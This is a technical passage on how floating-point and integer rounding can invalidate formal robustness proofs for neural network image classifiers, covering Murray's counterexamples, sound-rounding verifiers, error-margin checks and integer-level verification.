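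Murray tested three networks and found counterexamples for all of them. With 32-bit arithmetic, these occurred only at tiny radii, from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, and a search of the certified test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found none. When the same networks ran in 16-bit floating point, the radii were thousands of times larger, from about 0.0004 to 0.009. Developers often lower the precision of the arithmetic when they compress a network, so they may lose some of the safety that the 32-bit results suggest.

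Murray then altered the networks to magnify rounding errors. This cut the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The search found counterexamples for 24 of these certified images. On a similar network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it found counterexamples for 204 certified images. On one for CIFAR-10, it found them for 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are minimums because the search can miss counterexamples.

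A developer who trains a network and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic therefore faces little risk from rounding at ordinary radii, unless an attacker can choose borderline inputs. The risk is much greater when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, because a real-arithmetic proof cannot distinguish Murray's altered networks from the originals. Integer execution is a separate matter because its rounding steps are far coarser (a tenth in the two-neuron example).

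### Sound rounding in the verifier

One remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to widen its intervals to allow for the network's own rounding. Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers, including DeepZ, already do this for networks that add up each neuron's products directly.

A single bound can cover every order of addition. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounded operation. If a device adds n products in any order, the error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values. In 32-bit floating point, u is 2⁻²⁴, so for a neuron with 784 inputs the bound is about 0.005% of that sum. In 16-bit floating point, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the bound is more than a third of the sum, which is too large for most proofs. A device can avoid this by multiplying in 16 bits and adding in 32.

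These allowances accumulate from layer to layer and can make a proof fail even at 32 bits. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that allows for rounding. On most of the networks, the rounding allowances caused GPUPoly to lose most of its certificates. The guarantee also depends on the implementation. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware would invalidate it or require a different analysis.

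Modelling each floating-point operation exactly would avoid the allowances but takes far more computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how general software verifiers performed on 912 problems. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 right and 69 wrong in its best configuration. ESBMC made no mistakes in its basic configuration but settled only 162 problems, running out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211.

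A verifier that uses stored templates could adopt sound rounding without any change to the method. It would need sound rounding when it computes a query's shape, when it draws a box around that shape, and when it checks the template on the compressed suffix. Comparing the query's box with the template's box involves no arithmetic, so it adds no error. FANC's widening step, which comes before the template check, can stay approximate.

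### An error term in the margin

Murray's own remedy keeps the real-arithmetic analysis and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the device's outputs from the real-arithmetic ones anywhere in the region. A larger L would not be enough, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are.

In a simple version of this check, suppose that rounding changes each score by at most D. By the subtraction rule for difference bounds, the device's margin and the real margin then differ by at most 2D at any input. The certifier starts from the device's output at the original image and needs a guarantee about its output at a changed image, so the allowance counts twice. The measured margin must exceed

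L·ε + 4D.

The full method also checks that no value overflows, since its error bounds don't hold if one does.

The extra term makes the certifier accept fewer images. Murray reports that the reduction was small on every network except the one for CIFAR-10, where measurements from a 64-bit run tightened D enough to recover most of the lost images. The check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that the earlier counterexamples had refuted. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

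Templates would need separate error allowances for the prefix and the suffix. The verifier would enlarge each query's box by the prefix error before comparing it with the template. It would also check, once per template, that the template's margin exceeds twice the suffix error.

The same idea works for integer execution. In real arithmetic, the hidden box for I1 on the network rounded to quarters is [0.90, 1.35] × [0, 0.30]. Dividing by 4 and discarding the fraction lowers a hidden value by at most 0.075, so the box [0.825, 1.35] × [0, 0.30] covers every value the device can store. This box fits inside the template T = [0.7, 1.5] × [0, 0.5]. The device calculates the final scores without further rounding, so T's margin of 0.075 still applies. The argument holds only if the device has enough bits to store 1.35; otherwise, saturation could lower h1 by much more than 0.075.

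### Proving the integer program itself

A verifier can also model the device's integers directly, with the exact solvers or the box analysis described earlier.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get similar certainty from floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀·s₁. If the implementation's error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. With activations in tenths and weights in quarters, the step is 0.025, so rounding removes any error below 0.0125. All implementations within the limit then give the same result, even if they add in different orders. The developer has to train a network that works well with such coarse values, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for quantized networks than for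 ordinary ones.

They consider two other options less promising. A solver that uses exact fractions would probably be too slow, and its proofs would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Verifying a slightly larger region than the claim needs, such as ε = 0.1 for a claim about ε = 0.09999, gives no guarantee, because nobody has proved that the numerical error is smaller than the difference between the two regions.

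With box analysis, templates could also work directly on the integer program. In tenths, T becomes [7, 15] × [0, 5]. The integer suffix gives a first score of at least 4·7 = 28 and a second of at most 5·5 = 25, so T is valid. The integer hidden boxes are [9, 13] × [0, 3] for I1, calculated earlier, and [9, 14] × [0, 3] for I2. Both lie inside T, so one check of the suffix proves both queries for the device's arithmetic, assuming the device can store values up to 15.

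Precise shapes would be harder to adapt. If the device rounds every hidden value, DeepZ would need a new noise symbol for the rounding error of each neuron that isn't always off, even if the neuron is stable. DeepZ would become slower and less precise on both the queries and the templates. Nobody appears to have measured whether templates would still save time.
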